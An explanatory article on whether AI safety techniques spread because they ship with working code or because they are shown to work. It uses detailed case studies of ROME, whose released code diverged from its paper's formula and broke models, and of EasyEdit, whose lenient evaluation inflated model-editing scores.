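# AI safety techniques released with working code and those described only in papers: which spread, and why

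## Kinds of release, kinds of uptake and the two explanations

An AI safety technique is a procedure meant to make an AI system less harmful or to find out whether it is harmful. Examples include training models to refuse dangerous requests, deleting hazardous knowledge from them, and testing them for deceptive behaviour before release. Some techniques come with code that other people can run right away, while others are publicly available only as a paper or blog post, so anyone who wants to use them has to write the software again.

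Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has released some of its safety work as code and described some only in papers. In October 2025 it released Petri, a tool in which one AI model plays the user and tries to draw bad behaviour out of another, while a third model scores the conversation. Petri now installs with a single command. Its documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 ready-made scenarios and 38 scoring dimensions, so a newcomer can run a test before learning to design one. Outsiders can read about Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers but have no code to install. These filters read the traffic to and from Claude and block dangerous exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an improved version, which Anthropic reports running on live Claude traffic for a month.

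A technique released with working code may spread further than one described only in a paper, but people also go to some trouble to get techniques that work.

### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers called weights. During training, a program repeatedly shows the model some text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and many safety techniques are forms of it. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference.

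Running a trained model takes only its weights, a short program and a machine big enough to hold the weights, while training one takes data, code and often a lot of hardware. Somebody who has the weights can therefore use the model, and even fine-tune it further, without knowing how its makers trained it. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) sorts machine-learning papers into those with no code, those with a trained model and inference code, and those that also include training code. Safety techniques need a finer scale, because many of them are not models and because a paper without code may still provide a lot that others can use.

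### From an idea to a maintained toolkit

Six steps cover most of what authors publish, from the least usable to the most.

1. An idea only. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* proposes training a model against an adversary that describes dangerous situations instead of constructing them. It works the proposal out in equations and offers no system to run.
2. A paper with pseudocode, meaning a program written for human readers. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) gives pseudocode for JumpReLU, a design of sparse autoencoder (a tool that splits a model's internal activity into more readable parts).
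3. A paper with prompts or data. Anthropic published the written principles and prompts behind Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers, but not the training code.
4. Weights or inference code without training code. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two downloadable models that judge content against a policy the user writes. The release consists of weights, documentation and a short technical report.
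5. A full reference implementation, which is working code from the technique's own authors. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) points to the tool's public repository and mentions several outside research efforts that use it.
6. Inclusion in a maintained toolkit, a library that offers several techniques through one interface. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, where it runs on a general testing library called Inspect.

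Techniques move along this scale. The JumpReLU pseudocode came out in July 2024. A month later, *Gemma Scope* (2024) supplied trained JumpReLU autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, so researchers could download them instead of training their own.

A higher step on the scale does not always mean a more useful release. The missing training code for gpt-oss-safeguard matters little to most users, since they supply the policy when they run the model. The same gap is severe for a technique that alters a model, because outsiders can examine the weights of one treated model but cannot use them to treat a model of their own. Good pseudocode can also be more useful than its place on the scale suggests. The appendix to *Jumping Ahead* includes two short notes, one on training the logarithm of a threshold so that the threshold stays positive, the other on clipping negative values before they reach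 a later step. Without these notes, someone rebuilding the method could spend days on either problem.

Recording only whether a paper has code also leaves out a lot. Hicsonmez and colleagues point out that partial code often reproduces only some of a paper's experiments, and that many repositories have promised code "soon" for more than a year. They list three common reasons for holding code back: the authors had no time to tidy it, the person who wrote it left, or the company objected on legal, security or competitive grounds. Security is a bigger concern for safety work than for most machine learning, because a filter's code also shows people how to get round it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls the general problem the "transparency-security trade-off".

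### Research uptake and developer uptake

Research uptake is the use of a technique in other people's studies as a tool, a starting point or a baseline (an existing method that new ones are compared against). Developer uptake is its use in building, testing or running a model that reaches the public. A technique can have plenty of one and none of the other. For example, a method may appear in a hundred comparison tables but never be used in a product, while a filter that a company runs on every message may never be used in academic research.

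Anyone can count citations, uses as a baseline and forks to gauge research uptake, but each measures something slightly different. A citation may be only a passing mention. Use as a baseline is better evidence, since somebody probably ran the method. But researchers often choose baselines for convenience, and Hicsonmez and colleagues know of some who refuse on principle to compare their work with any paper that lacks code. Baseline counts therefore partly measure how a method was packaged. Forks, the copies of a repository that people make in order to modify it, show that people intended to do something with the code, but not whether they did.

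Downloads are the weakest evidence of uptake. In August 2026 the page for *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the larger of OpenAI's two safeguard models, showed 5,595 downloads over the previous month. Nobody can tell from that figure how many came from companies screening real traffic, from students, or from automated scripts fetching the same file every night. A download also marks a first try, which is a poor guide to lasting use. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's own developers, treats initial use and retention separately because different factors predicted them.

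The main public record of developer uptake is the system card (still often called by its older name, model card), a report on a model's properties and risks that companies commonly publish at release. Companies occasionally name a technique in the card. The contents list of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview includes external comparisons using Petri, and Anthropic also states that Petri has been part of its alignment assessment for every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. This is about as direct as evidence of developer uptake gets, although Anthropic also created Petri.

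Most documents are vaguer. In its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google and OpenAI, gives data filtering and "targeted unlearning" as examples of common mitigations. This shows which families of methods companies have in mind, but not which method any of them uses. Smaller developers publish less. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that about 65 mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially.

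The trend in disclosure is also discouraging. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they reveal, averaging about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of that fall may reflect changes to the index, since the team rewrote its indicators and added new companies between the two editions. The average is still low, and companies that do publish safety evaluations often leave out the detail an outsider would need to repeat them. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, found similar problems in one unusually long document. According to its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest results, and Anthropic did not explicitly tell users that it had added a background safeguard that lowers performance on advanced tasks.

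Some use leaves no public trace. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard as an open version of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI calls a core component of its safety systems. In some launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computing. Before October 2025 outsiders could not download, fork or benchmark anything of the kind, so every research measure of its use would have been zero. Outsiders can see even less of the models that companies run only for their own staff. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should report the safety mitigations on such models because outside oversight is so limited.

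Companies can also use public code without disclosing it. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) complains that tools and fine-tuning techniques from the open-source community often end up benefiting the laboratories that build closed models. Many developers also train open models partly on the output of other companies' models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that people who build on these open models cannot tell whether the models' refusals come from the developer's own safety work or from the model it copied. The absence of a technique from a system card is therefore weak evidence that the company does not use it. This makes any count of developer uptake a minimum, whereas a count of research uptake may be imprecise.

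### The two explanations

Packaging is everything that makes a technique easier to run, including code, documentation, simple installation, sensible defaults and a place in a toolkit. If the packaging explanation is right, then when two techniques have equally good evidence, the one that is easier to run will get more users. Weak methods with good code should also spread, and uptake should rise when code appears, even though nobody has learned anything new about whether the method works.

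Demonstrated effectiveness is public evidence that a technique works as described under realistic conditions. If this evidence drives uptake, people should rebuild a strong method when no code is released, and drop a weak one once independent tests show that it performs poorly, however convenient it is. Uptake should also jump after test results are published rather than after software is released.

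Both explanations could be true of the same technique at different times, if people first try techniques that are easy to use and then keep the ones that work. The Microsoft study's split between first use and retention is consistent with this, though it concerns coding assistants, which are very different from safety techniques. Doctoral students often can't spare the effort to rebuild a method from its paper, as a company with hundreds of engineers can, so packaging probably matters more for uptake among researchers than among developers. It will probably matter less for both groups as AI agents make rebuilding easier.

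The two explanations are hard to separate using real cases. Authors who believe in a method have more reason to clean up its code, so a method that spread because it was good can look as if it spread because of its code. Companies create the opposite bias when they hold back the methods they value most. Releasing code also lets outsiders test a method, so methods with code collect independent results, favourable or not, while the evidence for a closed method comes mostly from its owner. Well-known authors and institutions may also attract users whatever they release, a link that most of the 42 safety researchers surveyed for *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) accepted.

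Citation statistics link shared code to more citations but don't show whether the code is the cause. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) found that machine-learning papers that others could reproduce drew more citations, as did papers that shared their code. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (Zhou, Brunke and colleagues, 2023) found that popular code repositories tend to belong to highly cited papers. The code may have attracted readers to these papers, or readers may have come for the paper and then looked at the code.

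Single decisions can be just as mixed. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a project on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, reports choosing JumpReLU because it measured slightly better than rival designs and because the Gemma Scope autoencoders had performed well in practice. Both reasons concern effectiveness, but the second rests on experience with autoencoders that Google had trained and given away.

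The most useful cases are those where code and evidence lead to different predictions about uptake. ROME, which rewrites a single fact inside a model, and RMU, which removes hazardous knowledge, came with code, and the toolkits EasyEdit and OpenUnlearning include methods of these two kinds. DPO, a simple way of training a model on people's preferences between answers, also had public code from the start, as did Petri. RLHF, the older and more laborious form of preference training, reached the first chat assistants without public training code. Constitutional AI, the Constitutional Classifiers and character training (Anthropic's way of shaping Claude's personality) also came without it. Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders and on attribution graphs, which trace how a model's internal features combine to produce an answer, first appeared in papers, and public code followed later.

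| | Stronger public evidence | Weaker public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Code at publication | DPO; Petri | ROME and other editing methods in EasyEdit; RMU |
| No training or tool code at publication | RLHF in early chat assistants; Constitutional AI; Constitutional Classifiers | Character training; sparse autoencoders; attribution graphs |

DPO's success would fit either explanation. ROME and RMU are more useful for telling the two apart, because wide use of a weakly supported method would favour the packaging explanation. The Constitutional Classifiers are also useful, because anyone who wants them must pay to rebuild them. For sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, we can compare uptake before and after the code came out. A method's row in the grid is mostly a matter of record, but choosing its column takes judgement, and RMU or Petri could arguably go in the neighbouring cell.

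## ROME: a fact-editing method whose released code differed from its paper

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes a single fact in a language model without retraining it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, and its best-known demonstration makes a model treat the Eiffel Tower as a landmark in Rome. On the project page, Meng and colleagues give two reasons for finding where a model stores facts. One is to understand large networks. The other, which gives the method its appeal for safety, is to fix information that is wrong, biased or private.

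### How the edit works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a small network called an MLP, made of two weight matrices with a simple non-linear step between them. To find out which parts of the stack supply a fact, Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, a thousand factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added random noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, then restored the original internal values a few at a time to see which ones raised it again. Restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, recovered up to 6.6 points. Restoring the outputs of attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, recovered only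 1.6 points there.

They concluded that these MLPs work like a store of keys and values. The first matrix turns the subject into a list of numbers called a key. The second matrix, W, turns the key into another list, the value, which carries what the model knows about the subject. To insert a fact, ROME adds a correction Δ to W and leaves every other weight alone:

Δ = (v − Wk) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here k is the subject's key and v is the value the edit should produce. ROME finds v by searching for a value that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model categorizes the subject. Wk is the current value, so v − Wk is the change needed. C is a matrix describing how the entries of keys vary together, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys taken from Wikipedia text. The raised ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.

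The formula solves a least-squares problem. Meng and colleagues treat W as the best fit between all the model's existing keys and values. They then find the matrix that minimizes the total squared error while sending k exactly to v. In the solution, C⁻¹ reduces the change in directions that many other keys share, and the denominator is a number that sets the size of the change. Multiplying Δ by k cancels the fraction and leaves the gap, v − Wk. Δ is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name.

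A subject's key also depends on the words before the subject. The paper therefore defines k as the mean of the keys computed with different random snippets of text in front of the subject. This averaging should help an edit hold in many contexts.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their own set of 21,919 false statements. The overall score combines how often an edit works, how often it still works when the prompt is reworded, and how often facts about similar subjects stay unchanged. ROME scored 89.2 out of 100 on GPT-2 XL and 91.5 on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, while the best competing methods scored 66.9 and 68.7. Fifteen volunteers judged ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than a competing method's, but somewhat less fluent. Meng and colleagues describe ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, "not intended as a practical method for large-scale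 model training".

### The release and its users

The public repository, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, contains the method, the competing methods, notebooks for trying an edit, and a script that runs the whole evaluation. It also has instructions for adding a new method and running the same tests on it. To make an edit, a user only has to supply a prompt, a subject and the new answer. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the repository dates from February 2022 and had 569 stars (users' bookmarks) and 120 forks in October 2024. By August 2026 it had 778 stars.

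Meng and colleagues had also used other people's code to compare ROME with competing methods. They tested Knowledge Neurons with a reimplementation by the research group EleutherAI. For Knowledge Editor, they used another team's version because the official code did not edit GPT-2.

Researchers soon used ROME well beyond its original purpose. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) call it one of the most popular editing algorithms and say it is widely used in unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model, and in interpretability, the study of models' inner workings. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied it to Mamba, a design quite different from GPT, to find where such a model stores facts. That paper also notes a weakness in the original argument, since earlier work had found that the places tracing identifies are not necessarily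 where edits work best.

The original team built a successor, MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers so that it can insert thousands of facts. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues describe it in *Mass Editing Memory in a Transformer*, which also links to an adaptation of both methods for image generators. The LessWrong forum post *But is it really in Rome?* calls the ROME paper one of the most influential in prosaic alignment, the branch of safety research that works with present-day kinds of AI. Its author wrote it partly because many people in that community were surprised to hear of ROME's limitations.

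All of this is research uptake. None of these examples involves a developer running ROME on a model it ships.

### Single edits that wrecked a model

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (January 2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli used the default code from Meng's team to insert CounterFact statements one after another into the same model, testing both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Nearly every ROME edit succeeded until some point between the 100th and the 1,000th. Then the model abruptly lost its earlier edits and failed ordinary language tasks, and new edits began to fail.

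To test whether damage from earlier edits was to blame, they took the facts that had triggered the breakdown and inserted each into a fresh model as its first edit. Each one still broke the model. They called these disabling edits and found that such an edit moved the weights about 400 times as far as a normal one. MEMIT had no disabling edits, though it too broke down on GPT-J after about 1,400 edits in a row. They concluded that disabling edits were "a fundamental limitation of ROME".

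A month later, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, measured how often the problem occurred. They made each CounterFact edit separately on an unedited model and checked the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Single ROME edits ruined GPT-2 XL in 77 cases, GPT-J in 85 and Llama 2 7B in 21, which is under 0.4% of the dataset for each model. The most damaging edit to GPT-J cut its accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, from 75% to 52%, barely better than guessing.

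The usual tests were poor at detecting this. Average scores hid a handful of ruined models among thousands of working ones, and tests on zsRE, an older and easier dataset, showed no anomalies. One ruined copy of GPT-2 XL got a perfect score for leaving unrelated facts unchanged. Yang and colleagues noticed that when an edit ruined one of the two GPT models, the subject was usually a single common word at the start of the prompt.

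A third group, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), saw the same spikes but attributed them in *WilKE* to the choice of layer. They observed that ROME always edits the same layer of a given model, and that this layer was a bad choice for the problem facts. Their new method picks a layer for each fact. After 1,024 edits, it beat the leading existing methods by an average of 46.2% on GPT-2 XL and 67.8% on GPT-J.

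### Two keys where the paper has one

In March 2024 *Rebuilding ROME* gave a simpler explanation. Gupta and colleagues first searched the mathematics for a reason why some updates were so large, and found none. They then compared the paper's formula with the program. The paper uses the averaged key k throughout. In two places, the program instead used the plain key, computed from the prompt with no snippet in front. Writing the plain key as k₀, the code computed:

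Δ = (v − Wk₀) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k₀)

For most facts the two keys are similar and the difference hardly matters. A small invented example shows what happens when they are not similar. Keys have two entries, values have one, and C is the identity matrix, so it drops out. The averaged key is (1, 0), the plain key is (0.05, 1), W starts at (0, 0), and the edit should produce the value 1.

| | Paper's formula | Released code |
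|---|---|---|
| Denominator | 1 | 0.05 |
| W after the edit | (1, 0) | (20, 0) |
| Value for the averaged key | 1 | 20 |
| Value for the plain key | 0.05 | 1 |

The denominator falls from 1 to 0.05, so the update grows twentyfold. The plain prompt still produces exactly the right value, which helps explain how a disabling edit could count as a success on the edited fact. Any other key that resembles the averaged one now produces a value twenty times too large, and later layers cannot process it correctly.

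In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently identified the mismatch and explained why it affected so few facts. They measured an average denominator of 0.04 for the disabling edits on both GPT models, compared with 9.60 for normal edits on GPT-2 XL and 12.78 on GPT-J. In these models a token can draw information only from the tokens before it. The first token has none, so its key looks very different from the key of the same word in the middle of a sentence.

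Llama 2 did not collapse in most of these cases because its inputs always start with a marker, so the subject never comes first. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, Llama 2 and two other models that use one collapsed as well. Llama 2's own 21 cases of collapse, in which the subject's name usually ends in a full stop, remain unexplained.

### What the correction repaired

Gupta and colleagues wrote two consistent versions: r-ROME, which uses the averaged key everywhere, as the paper intended, and p-ROME, which uses the plain key everywhere. They compared both with the original code on 5,000 CounterFact edits and got the following overall scores.

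| | Original code | r-ROME | p-ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, separate edits | 89.32 | 92.22 | 91.42 |
| GPT-J, edits in sequence | 57.53 | 80.20 | 75.64 |
| GPT-2 XL, separate edits | 89.35 | 89.18 | 87.15 |

The correction matters most when edits are made in sequence, because a single disabling edit spoils every edit after it. When each edit is made to a fresh model, the correction brings a modest gain on GPT-J and none on GPT-2 XL. Even with the corrected method, a model gets gradually worse as edits accumulate. After 5,000 edits in a row, GPT-J's score for leaving similar subjects alone was about 60, compared with about 81 when each edit had a fresh model. Gupta and colleagues call this decline an inherent limitation that they did not overcome. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found similar trouble with other editing methods, which could weaken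 models' ability to summarise text and answer questions.

In an appendix, Meng and colleagues describe trying ROME without snippets, which should make the two keys identical and remove the mismatch. This came close to the safer design, but it lowered the score on GPT-2 XL from 89.2 to 86.1, so they kept the snippets. They did not realize the version without snippets was less dangerous, because edits that disabled the model were too rare for an average score to show the difference.

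Using consistent keys also revealed a weakness that the bug had hidden. When Yang and colleagues used the averaged key throughout, the worst perplexity among the edits that had disabled GPT-J fell from 25,909 to 52, close to the unedited model's 49. But the models mostly failed to learn those facts. Only 5% of the problem edits succeeded on GPT-2 XL, 31% on GPT-J and 19% on Llama 2, whereas normal edits usually succeed more than 90% of the time. The toy example has the same flaw, since the plain key produces 0.05 instead of 1 under the paper's formula.

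Their remedy was to put a random snippet of text before the question when using the edited model. Success on the problem edits then rose to 100% on both GPT models and 91% on Llama 2, although no more than a third of those edits still worked when the question was reworded. The fix is awkward in practice because someone has to know which questions need the extra text.

### What a paper-only release would have changed

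The public code clearly spread the error. Yang's group first saw the collapse when running ROME through the EasyEdit toolkit, so EasyEdit had evidently inherited the bug. In later research, one group mistook the bug for a fundamental limit, and another designed a new method, WilKE, around it. WilKE may still be a good idea, but part of its measured advantage probably came from avoiding a bug that changing a few lines of code would have fixed.

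Studies that made one edit at a time and reported averages probably need little revision, because the two versions of ROME score similarly on separate edits. Conclusions about long sequences of edits are much less reliable, because the original code made ROME look over 20 points worse than it was.

The release also made it possible to find the error, because the paper's formula is correct and reading it would not have revealed the problem. About two years passed between the release and the first report of disabling edits, but the diagnosis followed only two months after that report. The two-year delay is a reason not to assume that public code gets checked. Many people ran the program before anyone compared it with the equation line by line, which happened only after edits had started to break models.

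If Meng and colleagues had published only the paper, someone rebuilding ROME from the formula would probably have used one key throughout and never encountered a disabling edit. But each team would have made its own choices and its own mistakes, because even the instructions for the snippets are ambiguous. The main text describes 50 snippets, each 2 to 10 tokens long, while the appendix describes 20, half of them 5 tokens long and half 10. It would have been hard to tell whether a strange result came from the method or from the rebuild.

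The original fault would have stayed in the private code that produced the published scores. A correct rebuild on GPT-2 XL would have scored within a fraction of a point of the published result, so nobody would have had a reason to suspect a fault. Fewer people would have run the method, and they would have needed many runs to notice a failure affecting fewer than one edit in 200.

The correction has attracted little visible interest. Ecosyste.ms lists 11 stars and one fork for the r-ROME repository. Those figures understate its reach, since anyone can copy the changed lines into another program, and many people who star the original may want its tracing tools or dataset more than its edits. Still, r-ROME is public, free and better at the task where ROME failed worst. The original has browser demonstrations and ready-made comparisons, and it came out two years earlier. Its repository kept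 gaining stars after three groups had shown that ROME could destroy a model with one edit. ROME's first users had good test scores as well as good code to justify their choice, but its continued popularity owes more to packaging and habit.

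## EasyEdit: how a shared toolkit set the tests for model editing

By 2023 ROME was one of at least ten methods for changing what a language model knows, and their code was not compatible. Some methods needed the user to mark the subject of the fact, others had to train a second network first, and papers tested them on different tasks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued in *EasyEdit* that these differences made it harder to compare methods directly and create new ones. The group at Zhejiang University in China built a toolkit that runs many editing methods through one interface.

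### One interface for many methods

EasyEdit has three main parts. The editor converts a prompt and the new answer into the form a given model needs, the method part makes the change, and the evaluation part scores the result. Every method uses the same function, which accepts a request and returns an edited model, so a user can swap ROME for another method by loading a different settings file. EasyEdit also supplies default settings, including which layers each method should alter.

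Researchers in the field came to use the same scores to describe their results. Reliability is how often the model gives the new answer to the edited question, and generalization is how often it does so when the question is reworded. Locality measures whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same, and portability measures whether the model can reason from the new fact.

The 2023 paper covers three families of methods. Memory-based methods, such as SERAC and GRACE, keep new facts in a separate store and use it to answer relevant questions. Meta-learning methods, such as MEND, train a second network to predict how the weights should change. Locate-then-edit methods, such as ROME and MEMIT, alter the layers that seem to hold the fact. The toolkit also covers safety work, including a dataset and a method for making a model refuse harmful requests.

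EasyEdit's README lists T-Patcher, KE (Knowledge Editor, an early rival of ROME) and CaliNet as unsupported because of the toolkit's "limited compatibility". None of the three was tested in the later comparisons described below, but they are fairly old, so that may be as much because of their age as because EasyEdit doesn't support them.

Wang and colleagues published a first set of results on Llama 2 7B, using the question-answering dataset ZsRE. Reliability was 92.45% for ROME, 92.94% for MEMIT and 94.24% for MEND, compared with 56.94% for FT-L, a form of fine-tuning. They concluded that editing beats traditional fine-tuning on both reliability and generalization. Later work has undermined both the high scores for the editing methods and the low score for FT-L.

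### Users and repairs

EasyEdit had 2,723 stars and 344 forks on 26 February 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* list. ROME's own repository had less than a third as many stars six months later. EasyEdit is still active, and according to its README, a major upgrade in July 2026 brought compatibility with newer models and libraries. Its maintainers have also added methods, including AlphaEdit in October 2024 and UltraEdit in June 2025. Not all of the interest in the toolkit concerns weight editing. *EasyEdit2* (Xu, 2025) extended it to steering, which adjusts a model's behaviour while it runs, without changing its weights.

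EasyEdit's README credits ROME and four other projects for parts of its source code. Reusing that code saved a lot of work but also carried over the mismatch in ROME's program. By June 2024 EasyEdit also offered the corrected version, r-ROME, as a separate option, but users who chose "ROME" had no particular reason to choose r-ROME instead.

According to EasyEdit's changelog, the maintainers made more repairs in November 2024, fixing "computational bugs" in ROME and MEMIT and improving AdaLoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. They then updated the main results table in their survey, *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, with higher scores. The changelog entry links to a discussion of the bugs but does not describe them, so the entry alone does not show whether they included the mismatch. Either way, researchers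 who compared a new method with EasyEdit's ROME or MEMIT before the fix may have beaten a faulty version.

### From 96% to 38.5%

The larger problem was in the evaluation part. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well editing corrects mistakes that a model actually makes. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets, and kept only the questions that a given model got wrong. They then used EasyEdit to insert the right answers one at a time, each into a fresh copy of the model. For ROME, they used the corrected version; Yang and Sun had earlier helped trace the method's collapse to its code.

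On Llama 2 7B, six methods succeeded on average 38.5% of the time. Earlier papers had led readers to expect about 96%.

| Method | Questions answered correctly after the edit |
|---|---|
| FT-M (fine-tuning of one layer) | 61.1% |
| ROME (corrected) | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 55.2% |
| MEND | 33.3% |
| WISE | 21.6% |
| GRACE | 1.2% |

Most of the gap came from the way of testing, though QAEdit was also somewhat harder than the older datasets. Yang and colleagues ran both kinds of test with three models on QAEdit and on ZsRE and CounterFact, the two datasets that editing papers normally use. The average fell from 95.6% under the usual test to 38.9% under theirs on QAEdit, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE, and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

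The usual test helped the model in two ways that no real user could, one of which was to supply the correct earlier words of the answer. Suppose someone edits a model to answer "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", but the edit partly fails and the model starts its answer with "Albert". A user would then probably read "Albert Einstein". The test marks "Albert" wrong but replaces it with "Wilhelm" before the model predicts the second word. The model then produces "Conrad" and, given "Wilhelm Conrad", produces "Röntgen". If each word counts as one token, the model scores two out of three, or 67%, for an answer that would have been entirely wrong without this help.

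Researchers call this teacher forcing. It is normal in training, where the right answer is available, but in a test it stops one mistake from leading to the next.

The usual test also cuts the output off at the length of the right answer. In Yang and colleagues' Nobel example, the edited model gave Röntgen's full name and then kept repeating it. The test scores that answer as fully correct because it checks only the first three words. In another example, the model correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then went on to write that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd".

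Two smaller differences also mattered. Earlier editing papers tested each edit with the exact prompt used to make it, whereas Yang and colleagues put a short instruction before the question. The earlier papers also gave partial credit for each matching token, while Yang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, mark the whole answer right or wrong.

They then changed these conditions separately, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results can be arranged in sequence, with each row keeping the changes from the rows above it.

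| Test condition | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Model continues from its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Judge marks the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

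For every method except GRACE, the score falls most when the model has to end its answer by itself. GRACE loses most of its score when an instruction comes before the question, which suggests that it had tied the new answer to one exact prompt. The size of each drop depends on the order of the changes. It may also depend on details of the set-up, since ROME scored 69.1% in the full QAEdit run on the same model.

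The bottom row is strict about repetition. Yang and colleagues told the judge to reject an answer that repeats itself, even if every repetition is correct, although a user who read Röntgen's name six times would still have learned who won. The models failed to stop because editing code usually left out the end marker, the token that teaches a model where an answer finishes, as Yang and Sun report in a later paper discussed below. Perfect stopping would put ROME at about 78% in this experiment, well short of 98.5% but far above 55.6%. Some of the missing success was therefore due to a flaw in the shared code, which could be fixed without improving the editing method.

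### A thousand edits in a row

A model in real use would need many corrections, so Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another in the same model. Average success on QAEdit fell to roughly 10%. Most of that success came from FT-M, which averaged 40.5% across the three models, while the other five methods together averaged about 3%. ROME scored 0.1%, even with the corrected code.

After 1,000 edits, the models also kept only about a fifth of their performance on unrelated questions, averaged across the editing methods. GRACE preserved all of their performance on those questions, but hardly any of its edits worked.

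In a smaller experiment, Yang and colleagues gave MEMIT 100 edits in five batches of 20 and retested every earlier batch after each new one. The first batch worked well initially but deteriorated sharply as more were added, and later batches worked less well from the start. In tests with 1,000 edits, MEMIT did better with larger batches and best when it received all the edits at once. Even so, no combination of method and batch size reached 30% with Llama 3 8B.

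EasyEdit added the stricter test on 4 March 2025, before the paper appeared at the ACL conference that summer. The paper's lead author contributed the code. The changelog describes the stricter test as an addition to the toolkit's "original token-level teacher-forcing paradigm", so users can still run the older test.

### Fine-tuning as a weak baseline

Low scores for fine-tuning had been part of the case for specialised editing methods since EasyEdit's first results. Fine-tuning is the obvious alternative and requires no theory about where a model stores facts. If it worked, there would be less reason to use ROME or its successors.

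FT-L, the version of fine-tuning in those first results, was handicapped because it trained only on the last token of the answer. For "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", it would train on the end of the surname and ignore the rest. In March 2024, EasyEdit's developers added FT-M, which trains on the whole answer, and credited a user's suggestion. In the README's newer results for single edits on ZsRE, FT-M succeeds 99.98% of the time, against 96.77% for ROME, and does less damage to unrelated answers. The README also still includes the 2023 table, which lists fine-tuning at 56.94%.

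FT-M continued to look weak when edits came in sequence. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) traced this to the training procedure. Existing code trained on one fact until the model had learned it, then moved on to the next without going back. Ordinary fine-tuning passes through the whole training set several times.

To measure the effect of this, the researchers split 1,000 ZsRE facts into five groups and trained Llama 3 8B on them with FT-M. After one-at-a-time training, the model reproduced 96% of the facts in the last group but only 51% of those in the first. After five ordinary passes through the data, it reproduced at least 97% of every group.

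They then compared the two procedures on four fine-tuning methods, changing nothing else. On the same model and dataset, FT-M rose from 75.3% to 99.7% and AdaLoRA from 3.8% to 90.5%. FT-L stayed at zero, as expected for a method that trains on a single token. RoseLoRA, which restricts training to a very small share of the weights, also barely changed.

Retraining Llama with FT-M gave near-perfect recall but damaged the model, whose score on a set of general tests fell from 57.3 to 39.3. Yang and Tang's team reduced the damage by training on several facts at once and choosing the layer more carefully, a method they call LocFT-BF. After 3,000 ZsRE edits with LocFT-BF, the model answered 99.0% of the edited questions correctly and scored 57.0 on the general tests. With the best rival, RLEdit, it answered 66.7%, and with MEMIT 26.2%. All methods in this comparison had the missing end marker restored,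 and the models had to continue from their own words.

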